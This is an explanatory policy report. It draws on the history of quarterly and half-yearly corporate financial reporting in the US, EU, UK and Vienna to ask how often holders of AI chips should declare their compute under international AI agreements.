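# Quarterly or Semiannual: What Corporate Financial Reporting Suggests About How Often AI Compute Should Be Declared

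## What is reported, to whom, and why does the interval matter?

Securities law requires listed companies, whose shares the public can buy and sell on an exchange, to publish accounts at fixed times. Governments have argued for decades over whether companies should do so every three months or every six. Several have changed the rule, and the United States has changed it in both directions. By comparing companies before and after these changes, researchers can measure what an extra report costs and how it affects the figures.

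In AI policy, "compute" means the computing power that specialized chips supply. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would require holders of these chips to declare them regularly to a government or a treaty body. Whoever drafts the agreement has to decide how short the reporting interval can be before the figures get worse. No study has tested reporting intervals for AI compute. Corporate financial reporting is the closest well-studied case, but applying its findings to chips is an inference, because the difficulties of working out a quarter's profit may have little to do with those of counting servers.

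### One company's year

A large American company whose financial year runs from January to December files four financial reports for 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The SEC puts the reports online for anyone to read.

| Report | Latest date covered | Due | Filing lag allowed | Outside accountant's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 10-Q (quarterly) | March 31, 2025 | May 12, 2025 | 40 days | Review |
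| Form 10-Q | June 30, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 40 days | Review |
| Form 10-Q | September 30, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 40 days | Review |
| Form 10-K (annual) | December 31, 2025 | March 2, 2026 | 60 days | Audit |

The reporting interval is the time between the dates two successive reports refer to, here three months. The filing lag is the time between the date a report refers to and the day the company files it. The 2025 due dates come from a calendar by the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024). The 2026 date follows from the online text of the federal rule, the eCFR's *Form 10-K, for annual and transition reports* (2026), which gives the largest companies 60 days and smaller companies 75 or 90. All four deadlines would have fallen on a weekend, and the accounting firm PwC notes that the due date then moves to the next business day.

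Companies file a Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of the year. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the annual 10-K covers the fourth quarter, so readers who want that quarter's profit generally have to subtract the first three quarters' profit from the year's. Each 10-Q contains a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, management's commentary, disclosures about lawsuits, and certifications by the chief executive and chief financial officer. Companies also file a Form 8-K, generally within four business days, when certain important events happen between scheduled reports.

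Half-yearly rules would cut the table to two rows, June 30 and December 31. The EU, the UK, Hong Kong and Japan have such rules, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American companies do the same by filing one six-month report, Form 10-S, instead of the three Forms 10-Q. A report that covers a quarter or half of a year is called an interim report. From 2007 EU law also required a short, mostly descriptive report between the half-yearly ones, called the interim management statement, but it later dropped this requirement.

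Just before a new filing, the latest public figures are as old as the reporting interval plus the filing lag. If the company files on the last permitted day and publishes nothing sooner, outsiders rely on its September 30 position until March 2, when that position is 153 days old. On the same day under half-yearly reporting, they would be relying on its June 30 position, which would be 245 days old. Doubling the interval increases the maximum age by only about 60 percent, because the lag stays the same.

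An outside accountant looks at all four reports, but not equally closely. An audit tests the company's records and, if all is well, ends with an opinion that the accounts present its position fairly. A review consists mainly of comparing figures and questioning the finance staff, and the accountant then reports only whether anything came up that needs correcting. For example, an auditor may count boxes in the warehouse, while a reviewer would ask the finance department why inventory had gone up. The *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets American auditing standards, requires the accountant to state that a review is "substantially less in scope than an audit". Earlier wording of the standard left out any testing of records by inspection.

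### What a compute declaration would contain

A compute holder is a company or state body that owns or operates large numbers of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an AI chip as one that efficiently carries out the operations needed to develop or run AI, and gives NVIDIA's H100 as an example. Holders connect servers full of these chips into clusters, which they house in data centers. In a compute declaration, a holder tells a government or treaty body what AI chips it has, where they are, and what capacity its sites have.

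Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a duty as treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would register every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. The 90-day interval is close to the American reporting quarter, but Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study.

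A useful declaration would probably go further than that register by adding the owner, each site's power capacity and any planned additions. Ownership is hard to establish from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, and that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Power capacity gives a rough check on the chip count, since a site cannot run more chips than its electricity supply allows. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10 megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s. A 50-megawatt site with 10,000 declared H100s would therefore have enough power for about 40,000 more, and an inspector would want to know what the spare power was for. The recipient could use the planned additions to judge how quickly the rest of the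 declaration would go out of date.

Governments would want all this because they have few other ways of learning about chips that are already in use. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips and their key components, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect most chips already sold to come under control through declarations at the start of an agreement. Declarations also give inspectors a claim to check. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors visit declared data centers to confirm, among other things, that total computing power stays below the agreed limit. Once a list exists, a large group of chips missing from it is itself evidence of a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes a duty of "AI chip accounting", under which states would regularly update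 an international organization on the existence, locations, specifications and identifiers of their chips.

Arms control offers precedents, several of which Scher and colleagues cite. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships by tonnage, and under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the two sides exchanged site coordinates in a classified annex. Compute declarations might well stay confidential too, and would then have far fewer readers than a 10-Q. The naval treaty is a weak guide to the reporting interval, because battleships took years to build and a list of them aged slowly, whereas a data center can take delivery of thousands of chips in a few weeks.

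The interval would also matter less if someone watched the chips continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which holders report their chips once, inspectors confirm the report, and cameras or devices on the chips keep track of them afterwards. Periodic declarations matter most where such monitoring doesn't exist or covers only some sites.

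### Stocks, flows and four kinds of quality

A stock is an amount on a particular date, such as the chips a holder has on June 30. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the chips it bought between April and June. In company accounts, the balance sheet lists stocks, while profit is a flow. A compute declaration would consist mostly of stocks, with planned additions as the main flow.

Less frequent reporting affects profit figures and chip counts differently. A half-yearly profit figure still includes what the company earned in the spring, although the reader can no longer separate it from what the company earned in the winter. A half-yearly chip count omits chips that arrived in February and left in May. This allows window dressing, which means changing one's position shortly before a reporting date so that the report looks better than the rest of the period. For example, a holder might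 ship chips to an undeclared building on June 28 and bring them back on July 3.

"Data quality" covers at least four things, and changing the reporting interval can improve one while damaging another. Accuracy is how closely a reported figure matches the truth on the date it refers to. The difference between the two is the count error. If 52,000 chips were in the racks on June 30 and the declaration gives 50,000, the count error is 2,000. Completeness is whether the report covers everything it should. If a holder counts ten sites perfectly but forgets the eleventh, the report is incomplete and the total also has a count error. A declaration can also be accurate but incomplete, for example when the holder counts every chip correctly but leaves the power figures blank.

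Timeliness concerns how well a figure still describes the present. Staleness is the gap between the last reported figure and the true figure today, caused by change since the reference date. It is an amount of chips or money, and so differs from mere age: a year-old count at a site where nothing has moved has no staleness at all. (American securities lawyers use the word more loosely. As Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains, accounts in a share-offering document currently go "stale" after a fixed 130 or 135 days, whatever has happened to the company.)

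Comparability means that a reader can compare two figures, or add them up, and get a sensible answer. Deloitte warns that investors may find this harder if some companies report quarterly and others half-yearly. With chips, mismatched dates could also make totals wrong. Suppose one holder sells 5,000 chips to another in May. The seller's June 30 declaration excludes them, and the buyer's latest declaration, dated March 31, does not include them yet. The sum of the two declarations would omit 5,000 chips, even though both holders counted correctly. Shared counting rules matter as much as shared dates. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction, and they convert different chip models into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on operations per second.

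### The trade-off in numbers

An invented example shows why the shortest interval is not automatically the best. A compute holder has 200,000 chips and installs another 10,000 every month. Each declaration arrives one month after its reference date. The newest available figure is therefore one month old on the day it arrives, and it goes on aging until the next one replaces it. With steady growth, average staleness is

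monthly growth × (filing lag + half the reporting interval).

For half-yearly declarations, that comes to 10,000 × (1 + 3), or 40,000 chips. Quarterly declarations reduce it to 25,000 and monthly ones to 15,000. Shortening the interval further cannot bring it below 10,000 unless the lag shrinks too.

Suppose more frequent counts are less accurate. If staff count twice a year, they have time to walk through every building, and they miss 2,000 chips. If they count quarterly, they check some sites from purchase records and miss 5,000. If they count monthly, they copy the previous spreadsheet for the outlying sites and miss 30,000. Missed chips and chips installed after the count both make the declared figure too low, so the errors add up.

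| Reporting interval | Average staleness | Count error | Average total gap | Average total gap if the holder adds only 1,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 40,000 | 2,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| Three months | 25,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| One month | 15,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 31,500 |

For the fast-growing holder, the quarterly declaration is the most accurate, and the monthly one is less accurate than the half-yearly one. For a holder growing a tenth as fast, the half-yearly declaration is the most accurate. If the staff had double-counted chips instead of missing them, the two errors would have partly canceled out, and the total would have looked more accurate than the counting was.

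Anyone who knows roughly how fast a holder is growing can estimate staleness in advance. The count errors are made-up figures, and real errors need not rise with more frequent reporting. A holder whose inventory system updates automatically might count as accurately every month as twice a year, and practice might even make the staff better at it. Company accounts can help here, since researchers have studied the errors in quarterly and annual figures. But the American 10-Q is filed sooner after the period it covers than the 10-K and is checked less thoroughly, so if quarterly figures turn out to be worse than annual ones, the haste or the lack of an audit could be the reason. A treaty body could avoid both without lengthening the interval.

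## Why does the United States require quarterly reports, and what would its 2026 proposal change?

Doubts about whether anyone can measure three months of business accurately are older than the 10-Q. They held the SEC back from requiring quarterly profit figures for about two decades, and it changed the reporting interval several times before settling on the present rule in 1970. The SEC gives this sequence in its 2026 proposal:

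| Years | Interim report the SEC required | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1953 | Quarterly | Sales only |
| 1953–1955 | None | None |
| 1955–1970 | Half-yearly (Form 9-K) | Sales and profit, without a detailed balance sheet |
| Since 1970 | Quarterly (Form 10-Q) | Financial statements under common accounting rules |
| Proposed in 2026 | Quarterly or half-yearly, as the company chooses | As in today's 10-Q |

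### From sales figures to Form 10-Q

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC require quarterly reports, but the New York Stock Exchange required them first. *Do the Securities Laws Promote Short-Termism?* (Park, 2020) describes how the exchange made its listed companies report quarterly in the 1930s, partly to set itself apart from less demanding rivals, but let them decide much of what the reports contained. In 1939 the exchange cautioned that quarterly figures could be no better than careful estimates, because companies in some industries could not properly calculate their costs for a three-month period.

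The SEC's own quarterly rule began in 1945, when it required quarterly reports from certain companies in war production, according to *From 10-Q to 10-H?*, a paper from NCPERS, an association of American public pension funds. When the war ended, SEC staff disagreed about what to keep, as commissioner Paul Rowen recounted in a 1955 speech, *Current Administrative Problems Under the Securities Acts*. The chief accountant wanted to require only sales figures because they are definite and easy to compute, though he conceded that they could mislead readers about profit. The SEC took his advice in 1946. In 1949 it wrote that it would have liked profit figures as well, but that many companies' accounting systems could not yet produce reasonably reliable ones every quarter.

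The SEC proposed requiring quarterly profit-and-loss statements anyway in October 1952. Of the 381 letters it received, 357 were against and 13 in favor. Most objectors complained about the work. Quarterly figures were also bound to be less reliable than annual ones, and objectors feared being sued over them under Section 18 of the 1934 act, which makes companies liable for false statements in their filings. Some argued that a formal quarterly statement would look more accurate than it was. The SEC dropped the plan in March 1953.

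Then, with its budget shrinking, the SEC reconsidered the sales reports too. Rowen reported that a little over 2,000 companies had filed 8,297 of them in the year to June 1953, and that handling them had taken SEC staff about six person-years. That is just under an hour and a half per report, if a year's work is 2,000 hours. The staff had also sent roughly 400 letters asking for missing reports and another 200 asking for corrections. That is about one correction letter for every 40 filings, even though the form had little more on it than a sales figure. When the SEC suggested abolishing the reports, more than 340 people wrote to agree and 46 to object. It repealed the rule on October 9, 1953. Its notice in the Federal Register (1953) mentions a review of which requirements it could cut "without a material adverse effect upon the public interest".

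The workload of the agency receiving the reports therefore helped end the first American quarterly rule. A treaty body collecting compute declarations from states would have far fewer than 2,000 senders, but it would probably need much longer than an hour and a half to check each list of data centers.

For the next 20 months companies owed the SEC no interim report. Some people asked for one, and in June 1955 the SEC compromised by introducing the half-yearly Form 9-K, due 45 days after the period ended. Rowen explained that the staff preferred a short list of figures once in mid-year, because a full profit-and-loss statement for a short period might suggest an accuracy it did not have. Companies usually settled their taxes and inventories only at the end of the year, so any earlier profit figure rested on assumptions about both. For that reason the staff also wanted to exempt the new form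 from Section 18.

By the late 1960s pension funds and other large investors had become more important, and Park suggests that the SEC was responding to their needs when it returned to quarterly reports. Commissioner Francis Wheat led a staff review of the whole reporting system from 1967 to 1969. His team found that the quarterly reports companies prepared for the stock exchanges ranged from extremely useful to "extremely poor and uninformative". Professional investors told the team that they hardly used Form 8-K, according to the chapter *Registration and Reporting Under the '34 Act* (1969) of the resulting Wheat Report. Many 8-Ks contained a single item of little value, and nobody knew when a company would file its next one. These investors wanted a quarterly financial summary prepared to reasonably specific standards.

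Wheat's team recommended condensed, unaudited earnings figures for the first three quarters, and wanted to exempt them from Section 18 because they would still contain estimates. That exemption still covers the financial statements in today's 10-Q, and the SEC would extend it to Form 10-S. The team also considered monthly or quarterly updates as detailed as a share-offering document, but rejected them as impracticable.

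In the same chapter, the team also chose a different interval for each kind of information. It wanted companies to report earnings and debts every quarter and describe their property once a year. Data on oil and mineral reserves were harder to obtain, and the team thought every three or five years might be enough. Companies should report a major purchase or sale of assets within 10 days of signing. Part of the team's case for reporting debts more often was window dressing: investors saw the figures only once a year, "sometimes following the application of certain cosmetic procedures". Drafters of a compute agreement could follow this approach by asking for chip counts every quarter, site power capacity every year and notice of large transfers within days. This is an inference from the design of company reports, and nobody has tested it on chips.

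The SEC adopted Form 10-Q on October 28, 1970, to set uniform standards for all reporting companies and to get detailed figures supporting what they announced through the exchanges. The interval has stayed at three months, but the checks on the figures have changed. Park points to a 1977 law that required companies to keep accurate books and a system of internal controls. A December 1999 SEC rule first required an outside accountant to review the quarterly statements. Park argues that because of these and other measures, investors came to judge companies by a report they had once distrusted. If he is right, the reliability of a quarterly figure depends partly on record-keeping and checks, which a regulator can improve without lengthening the interval. Compute holders' chip records might improve in the same way, though the history of the 10-Q doesn't show that they would.

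### Two presidential requests

The quarterly rule caused little controversy for almost 50 years. Critics later linked it to short-termism, which means raising this quarter's profit at the expense of the company's long-run value. In August 2018, after talking to the head of Pepsi, President Trump asked the SEC in a tweet to consider letting companies report every six months. The SEC responded in December by requesting comment on the reporting interval and its possible link to short-termism, and it held a public roundtable in July 2019.

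The replies were divided, and so were companies. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq surveyed 183 listed companies and found that 75 percent thought half-yearly reporting would benefit them or their investors. The Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, asked 130 companies whether the SEC should at least let smaller and newer companies choose. Of these, 45 percent said yes and 34 percent were unsure.

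No rule followed. In its 2026 history of the subject, the SEC notes that opinion was split but does not explain why it stopped there. The weakness of the short-termism argument may have been one reason. In 2020, Park pointed out that many companies had reported quarterly for decades before anyone complained about it. He blamed short-term pressure mainly on the quarterly profit forecasts that became widespread by the mid-1980s. He argued that requiring fewer reports would leave those forecasts in place and would probably increase insider trading.

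Trump repeated his call in a social media post in September 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers* (2026). This time the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supported it. He discussed the idea on CNBC on September 19 and defended it in the Financial Times later that month, according to Mondaq's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency*. On September 30 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange in San Francisco, formally petitioned the SEC for a half-yearly option. *Two Good to Be True?*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, adds that Nasdaq also backed such an option and that Atkins promised to "fast-track" it.

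### What the May 2026 proposal would change

The SEC published its proposal on May 5, 2026, as File S7-2026-15. It would let every company that now files Form 10-Q, whatever its size, choose to report half-yearly instead. Companies that raise up to $75 million a year under a lighter set of rules already file half-yearly reports, and 448 of them did so in 2025.

Form 10-S would have the same contents as the 10-Q but cover six months. An outside accountant would review the figures but not audit them. The deadline would stay at 40 days after the period ends for larger companies and 45 for the rest, so the proposal would lengthen the reporting interval but not the filing lag. The second half of the year would appear only as part of the annual figures in the 10-K. The SEC had also moved to half-yearly reports in 1955, but with a form much thinner than today's 10-Q or the proposed 10-S.

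A company would choose semiannual reporting by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K. In the SEC's example, a company with a calendar financial year files its 2026 10-K in March 2027 with the box ticked, and its next periodic report is the Form 10-S it files in August. Its investors might learn only in March that they will get no 10-Q in May. The SEC asked the public whether investors should have earlier notice.

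The choice would bind the company for that financial year and would lapse unless the company ticked the box again in the next 10-K. The company could correct a box ticked by mistake, but only until its first 10-Q would have been due. Private companies would make their first choice when they registered to sell shares to the public. A company returning from half-yearly to quarterly reports would need to prepare quarterly figures for the previous year and have an accountant review them, because each 10-Q has to show the same quarter of the year before.

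Critics worry that a company expecting bad news would choose the longer interval. Letting compute holders choose their interval would have a further drawback, because declarations with different reference dates can miss chips that change hands in between. There is no obvious reason for a compute agreement to offer that choice.

The SEC responds to the concern about lost information mainly by arguing that companies now announce important events much faster than they did when it last required half-yearly reports. In 1970, a company had until 10 days after the end of the month to file an 8-K, so investors might wait until July 10 to read about something that happened on June 1. The general deadline is now four business days, and the SEC greatly expanded the list of reportable events in 2003 and 2004. Since 2000, a company that gives important information to selected analysts or investors has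 also had to publish it.

This answer is weaker for profit than for events. Companies usually announce quarterly results in a press release attached to an 8-K, but no accountant has to review the release and no general rule requires companies to publish it. The SEC acknowledges that a company choosing half-yearly reports might stop issuing these releases. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before chips move, which is similar to an 8-K. If holders gave this notice reliably, the interval between full declarations would matter less. But a full count can also reveal a transfer that a holder failed to announce, which additional notice rules cannot do.

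The SEC asked for views on several other designs. It could limit the half-yearly option to smaller companies, run a pilot, require half-yearly reporting from everyone, or keep quarterly reporting but require less in each 10-Q. The last design is worth considering for compute declarations because it would shorten each report before changing how often reports are due.

### Arguments, public response and status

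In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins defends the proposal mainly as a matter of choice, arguing that a rigid rule has stopped companies and their investors from deciding which reporting interval suits them. Under the proposal, a company could weigh the cost and management time of quarterly reports against what its investors expect and what it would pay to raise money. Atkins hopes a lighter burden will persuade more companies to go public and stay listed, and he presents the proposal as part of an agenda he calls "Make IPOs Great Again" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public). Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*, put the benefits at about $394 million a year.

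The SEC gives the example of a young biotechnology company with no revenue. Its investors care about clinical trials and regulators' decisions, and they learn little from a quarterly profit statement. Quarterly declarations from a compute holder whose stock of compute barely changes would similarly add little information.

Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports opposition to the proposal from professional bodies on the investors' side: the Investment Adviser Association; the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners; and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts. They warn that half-yearly filing would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. If so, higher research costs for the people who read company reports would offset part of what companies saved.

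The size of the gaps would depend on what companies kept publishing voluntarily. The *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites evidence that voluntary earnings announcements already give investors useful detail before the 10-Q. It also cites research on a period when some traders received these announcements before others, which found that early access can give traders an advantage. The letter argues that regulators should not assume small investors are helpless without a quarterly 10-Q, but that fair access to voluntary announcements would matter more if the 10-Q became optional.

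The public had sent more than 170,000 original letters about the proposal by August 8, and 99.5 percent of them opposed it. The count is by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, and was reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page that urges people to write in, gives a total of over 200,000. The campaign says Atkins thinks the letters reflect a misunderstanding of the proposal.

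These numbers show how strongly the letter writers felt, but they are poor evidence of how the change would affect the quality of company figures. In 1952 and 1953, almost as large a majority of letters took the opposite side, and their main complaint was the work of preparing reports.

The SEC had asked for comments by July 6, 2026, but in August Keep It Quarterly was still urging people to write, saying their letters would go on the official record. The SEC's page for the file, last updated on July 31, lists the measure as a proposed rule and notes that staff were still posting comments. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), featuring four accounting professors from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, still described it as a proposal and said it overstates its benefits and understates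 its harms. In late November 2026, then, American companies still had to file a 10-Q for each of the first three quarters.

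## What happened when Europe required quarterly reports and then dropped the rule?

One alternative the SEC listed was to keep quarterly reports but require less in each. The EU introduced a similar rule in 2007 and repealed it in 2013. Countries and stock exchanges then loosened their own rules at different times and by different amounts, so researchers can compare what companies published under the different rules.

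### A quarterly report without accounts

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had tried for about a decade to make listed companies in every member state publish quarterly accounts. Several governments objected, including the UK's. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) describes the outcome as a compromise in which companies would publish a report between their half-yearly ones, without a balance sheet or income statement.

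The compromise became Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive 2004/109/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), known as the Transparency Directive. A directive sets goals that national laws must meet, and member states had until January 2007 to pass those laws. In each half of the year, a company's managers had to publish an interim management statement. They had to explain the important events and transactions since the half-year began and their effect on the company's finances, and give a "general description" of its financial position and performance. The article did not require any specific figures. Companies that already published quarterly financial reports were exempt.

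The timing was loose too. Companies had to publish the statement at least ten weeks after the half-year began and at least six weeks before it ended, and it covered the period up to the day of publication. A company with a calendar financial year could publish its first statement on any day from about March 12 to May 19. Statements were current when published, but two companies' statements might refer to dates almost ten weeks apart. That hardly matters to investors reading about one company at a time, but if compute declarations worked this way, the mismatched dates would make their total unreliable.

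In the UK the rule applied to financial years starting on or after January 20, 2007. The regulator repeated the directive's general wording and left companies to work out what a good statement looked like. Accountants told Pozen and colleagues that outside auditors rarely reviewed the quarterly reports.

### Why the EU repealed it

*Directive 2013/50/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) abolished the quarterly reporting requirement because it was a significant burden for many small and medium-sized companies without being necessary to protect investors, and because it encouraged companies to pursue short-term results. Neither reason concerns accuracy, so the repeal is not evidence that the quarterly reports were inaccurate.

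The UK had reached a similar view through a review of its stock market. According to the UK government's *Kay Review sets out measures to transform UK equity markets*, Business Secretary Vince Cable commissioned the review in June 2011 from John Kay, an academic and journalist. In his final report, in July 2012, Kay concluded that short-termism was a real problem, caused mainly by a loss of trust and by badly aligned incentives among the intermediaries between savers and companies. Ending mandatory quarterly reporting was only the eleventh of his 17 recommendations. According to a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher, *The Kay report tackling short termism in the UK equity markets*, he wanted companies to write short, high-quality narrative reports instead.

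A lawyer at a prominent UK firm told Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, that lawmakers acted on this recommendation because quarterly reports were an easy and symbolic target, whereas legislating to change how directors and fund managers behave would have been difficult. That is one person's opinion, but it fits the order of events.

The 2013 directive also extended the deadline for half-yearly reports to three months after the period ends. The annual report is due within four months. A company that used all of this time and published nothing else would leave investors relying on its June 30 position until April 30, when that information would be 304 days old, compared with a maximum of 245 days in the earlier American half-yearly example. The EU relaxed both the reporting interval and the filing deadline, while the SEC's proposal would change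 only the interval.

Member states could no longer require quarterly reports unless the reports were not a disproportionate financial burden, especially for smaller companies, and their content was in proportion to what investors used in their decisions. Before imposing such a rule, a government had to assess whether the rule would encourage short-termism or make it harder for small companies to list. Banks and other financial institutions were an exception, and governments could still ask them for additional reports. Stock exchanges could also require additional reports from some or all of the companies they listed. Several did so for their top segments, which is why the effects in Frankfurt and Vienna look different from those in London.

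Member states had until November 2015 to comply, but the UK moved a year early. *Removing the Transparency Directive's requirement to publish interim management statements* (2014), a July consultation paper from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's securities regulator, proposed the change at the Treasury's request. Twenty organizations and individuals replied, and most were in favor. One opponent doubted that the statements required much work beyond what companies already did for internal purposes. Others worried that voluntary reports would become inconsistent. In its November policy statement, the regulator accepted that the extra burden was not always clear, but said it had to implement EU law anyway. It ended the rule on November 7, 2014, and said it would give no guidance on voluntary reports.

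### More reports with fewer figures

Nallareddy and colleagues studied UK companies outside the financial sector, using data from 2005 to 2015. They checked company websites by hand to find out which companies had reported quarterly, because the standard commercial databases fill in missing quarters. If a company reported a half-year profit of £10 million, for example, a database might show two quarters of £5 million each. A treaty body could create the same problem if it filled in a missing chip count with an average and didn't label it as an estimate.

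The companies fall into two groups. Voluntary reporters had published some kind of quarterly report before 2008, and switchers began only when the rule required it. A report counted as quantitative if it gave both sales and earnings (profit). The figures below come from the paper's yearly counts.

| Year | Companies in sample | Voluntary reporters giving sales and earnings | All companies giving sales and earnings | All companies giving guidance |
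|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 504 | 82 of 155 | 16% | 28% |
| 2006 | 744 | 98 of 219 | 13% | 28% |
| 2007 | 737 | 81 of 224 | 11% | 31% |
| 2008 | 718 | 50 of 203 | 10% | 30% |
| 2009 | 707 | 31 of 193 | 7% | 37% |
| 2010 | 669 | 33 of 173 | 8% | 50% |

In 2005 fewer than a third of the companies published any quarterly report. From 2008 all of them did, but the share giving both sales and earnings fell from 16 percent in 2005 to 8 percent in 2010. Among companies that had already reported voluntarily, it fell from 52 percent to 19 percent. Of the 515 companies that began reporting when the rule required it, 25 gave both figures in 2008, but a larger number of the voluntary reporters stopped giving them.

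To see what the reports contained instead, the researchers read 100 of them from 2010. Ten included both an income statement and a balance sheet. Another 47 gave neither sales nor earnings but had other numbers, such as measures common in the company's industry, and 36 had only descriptive content, such as a confirmation of the company's forecast for the year. The reports averaged five pages and ranged from one to 40. "Qualitative" is a slightly misleading label for the reports that failed the test, since many of them had figures, but the figures differed from one company to the next, which was a problem for readers.

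Nallareddy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reports contained less. The regulator required little and had openly accepted descriptive reports. Companies that had been publishing sales and earnings voluntarily may have taken this as a sign that they could do less. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not ask companies why they cut back, and other explanations are possible.

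### How much of this did the rule cause?

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effects from those of other changes at the same time, including the global financial crisis in 2008. Companies with bad results may have preferred to leave them out of their reports. For some other outcomes, Nallareddy and colleagues compared switchers with voluntary reporters and checked whether the gap between the two groups changed, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. They found, for instance, that the rule had virtually no effect on investment. They could not use this method for the content of quarterly reports, because the switchers had published none before the rule. They also repeated their analysis of investment and analyst coverage using 2011–2013 instead of the crisis years, but they do not describe such a check for content.

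The odds that a voluntary reporter left out sales or earnings were 3.67 times as high under the rule as before it, after adjustment for company size, profitability, debt and several other characteristics.

The number of voluntary reporters giving both figures fell only after 2007, although the percentages seem to show an earlier decline. Their share of all voluntary reporters dropped from 52 percent in 2005 to 36 percent in 2007, but their number hardly changed, from 82 to 81. The share fell because the group had 70 more companies with descriptive reports. Between 2007 and 2010, the number giving both figures fell from 81 to 33, while the whole group shrank by less than a quarter. In the 2021 journal version, Nallareddy and colleagues call the decline in quantitative reports "dramatic". The timing supports them on the voluntary reporters, but it doesn't show whether the rule or the crisis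 caused the decline.

The link between the rule and guidance, meaning management's own forecasts of sales or earnings, is weaker. The share of companies giving guidance for the year rose from 28 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2010. The researchers attribute part of this increase to companies' new habit of issuing a forecast at the start of the year and confirming or revising it in each quarterly report. But the share dipped slightly in 2008, when the rule began to affect most companies, and most of the increase came in 2010. The increase was also about as large among voluntary reporters as among switchers, even though only the switchers had to start reporting more often. Something other than the additional reports probably caused much of it.

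### Few companies stopped when they could

In IR Impact's *Transparency the best policy?* (2013), Emma Burdett of the UK's Investor Relations Society predicted that some companies would give up even the interim management statement once it became optional. By October 2016, only 45 companies, or 9 percent of the sample, had stopped quarterly reporting. This figure is also relevant to how many American companies might choose Form 10-S. IR Impact's *Europeans weigh quarterly reporting* names the drinks company Diageo and the energy company National Grid among those that cut back after the rule ended.

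The companies that stopped tended to be small, and energy companies were more likely to stop than others. Those that stopped had also been less likely to give guidance beforehand (51 percent, compared with 72 percent of those that continued). Only nine of the 45 that stopped (20 percent) had reported quarterly before the rule, but the share was almost the same among companies that continued (22 percent). Pozen and colleagues see the low number as a further sign that the companies that stopped were reluctant to disclose, but the argument is weak because the two shares are so similar.

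Practitioners told the researchers that so many companies kept reporting quarterly because they already had the procedures, so the next report cost little. Investors might also take stopping as a sign of trouble. Some managers liked having a regular occasion to present their results, and feared that analysts would otherwise draw conclusions about their companies from American competitors.

Companies that stopped reporting quarterly were more likely than those that continued to lose analysts who published forecasts of their profits. The remaining analysts' forecasts did not become measurably less accurate. The evidence for the loss of coverage is limited because it covers only one year before the change and one year after, and only 45 companies that chose to stop. Nallareddy and colleagues adjusted for size, guidance and industry, but a declining business might have led a company both to stop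 reporting quarterly and to lose analysts.

Pozen and colleagues found that companies that continued quarterly reporting after 2014 mostly kept publishing descriptive reports, so the missing figures did not return after the repeal either.

### Vienna changed the content first

The Vienna Stock Exchange changed its rules in two steps, which makes it easier to separate the effect of less detailed reports from the effect of less frequent ones. *The Consequences of Abandoning the Quarterly Reporting Mandate* (Bornemann, Moosmann and Novotny-Farkas, 2025) studies 35 companies in the exchange's top segment, the prime market. Until 2015 these companies had to publish quarterly accounts under IAS 34, the international standard for interim reports, which requires notes that explain the figures and how the company arrived at them. In November 2015 the exchange kept the quarterly rule but dropped the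 standard, so companies could leave out the notes. In February 2019 it made quarterly reports voluntary.

By 2018, 17 companies no longer followed IAS 34. Twelve left out the notes, and the other five only removed the sentence saying that they complied. Larger changes came after the second step.

| Content of the quarterly report | Companies in 2018 | Companies in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Management report, full set of accounts and notes | 23 | 10 |
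| Management report and full set of accounts | 12 | 13 |
| Full set of accounts only | 0 | 3 |
| Management report and summarized accounts | 0 | 3 |
| Press release, presentation or summary of results only | 0 | 6 |

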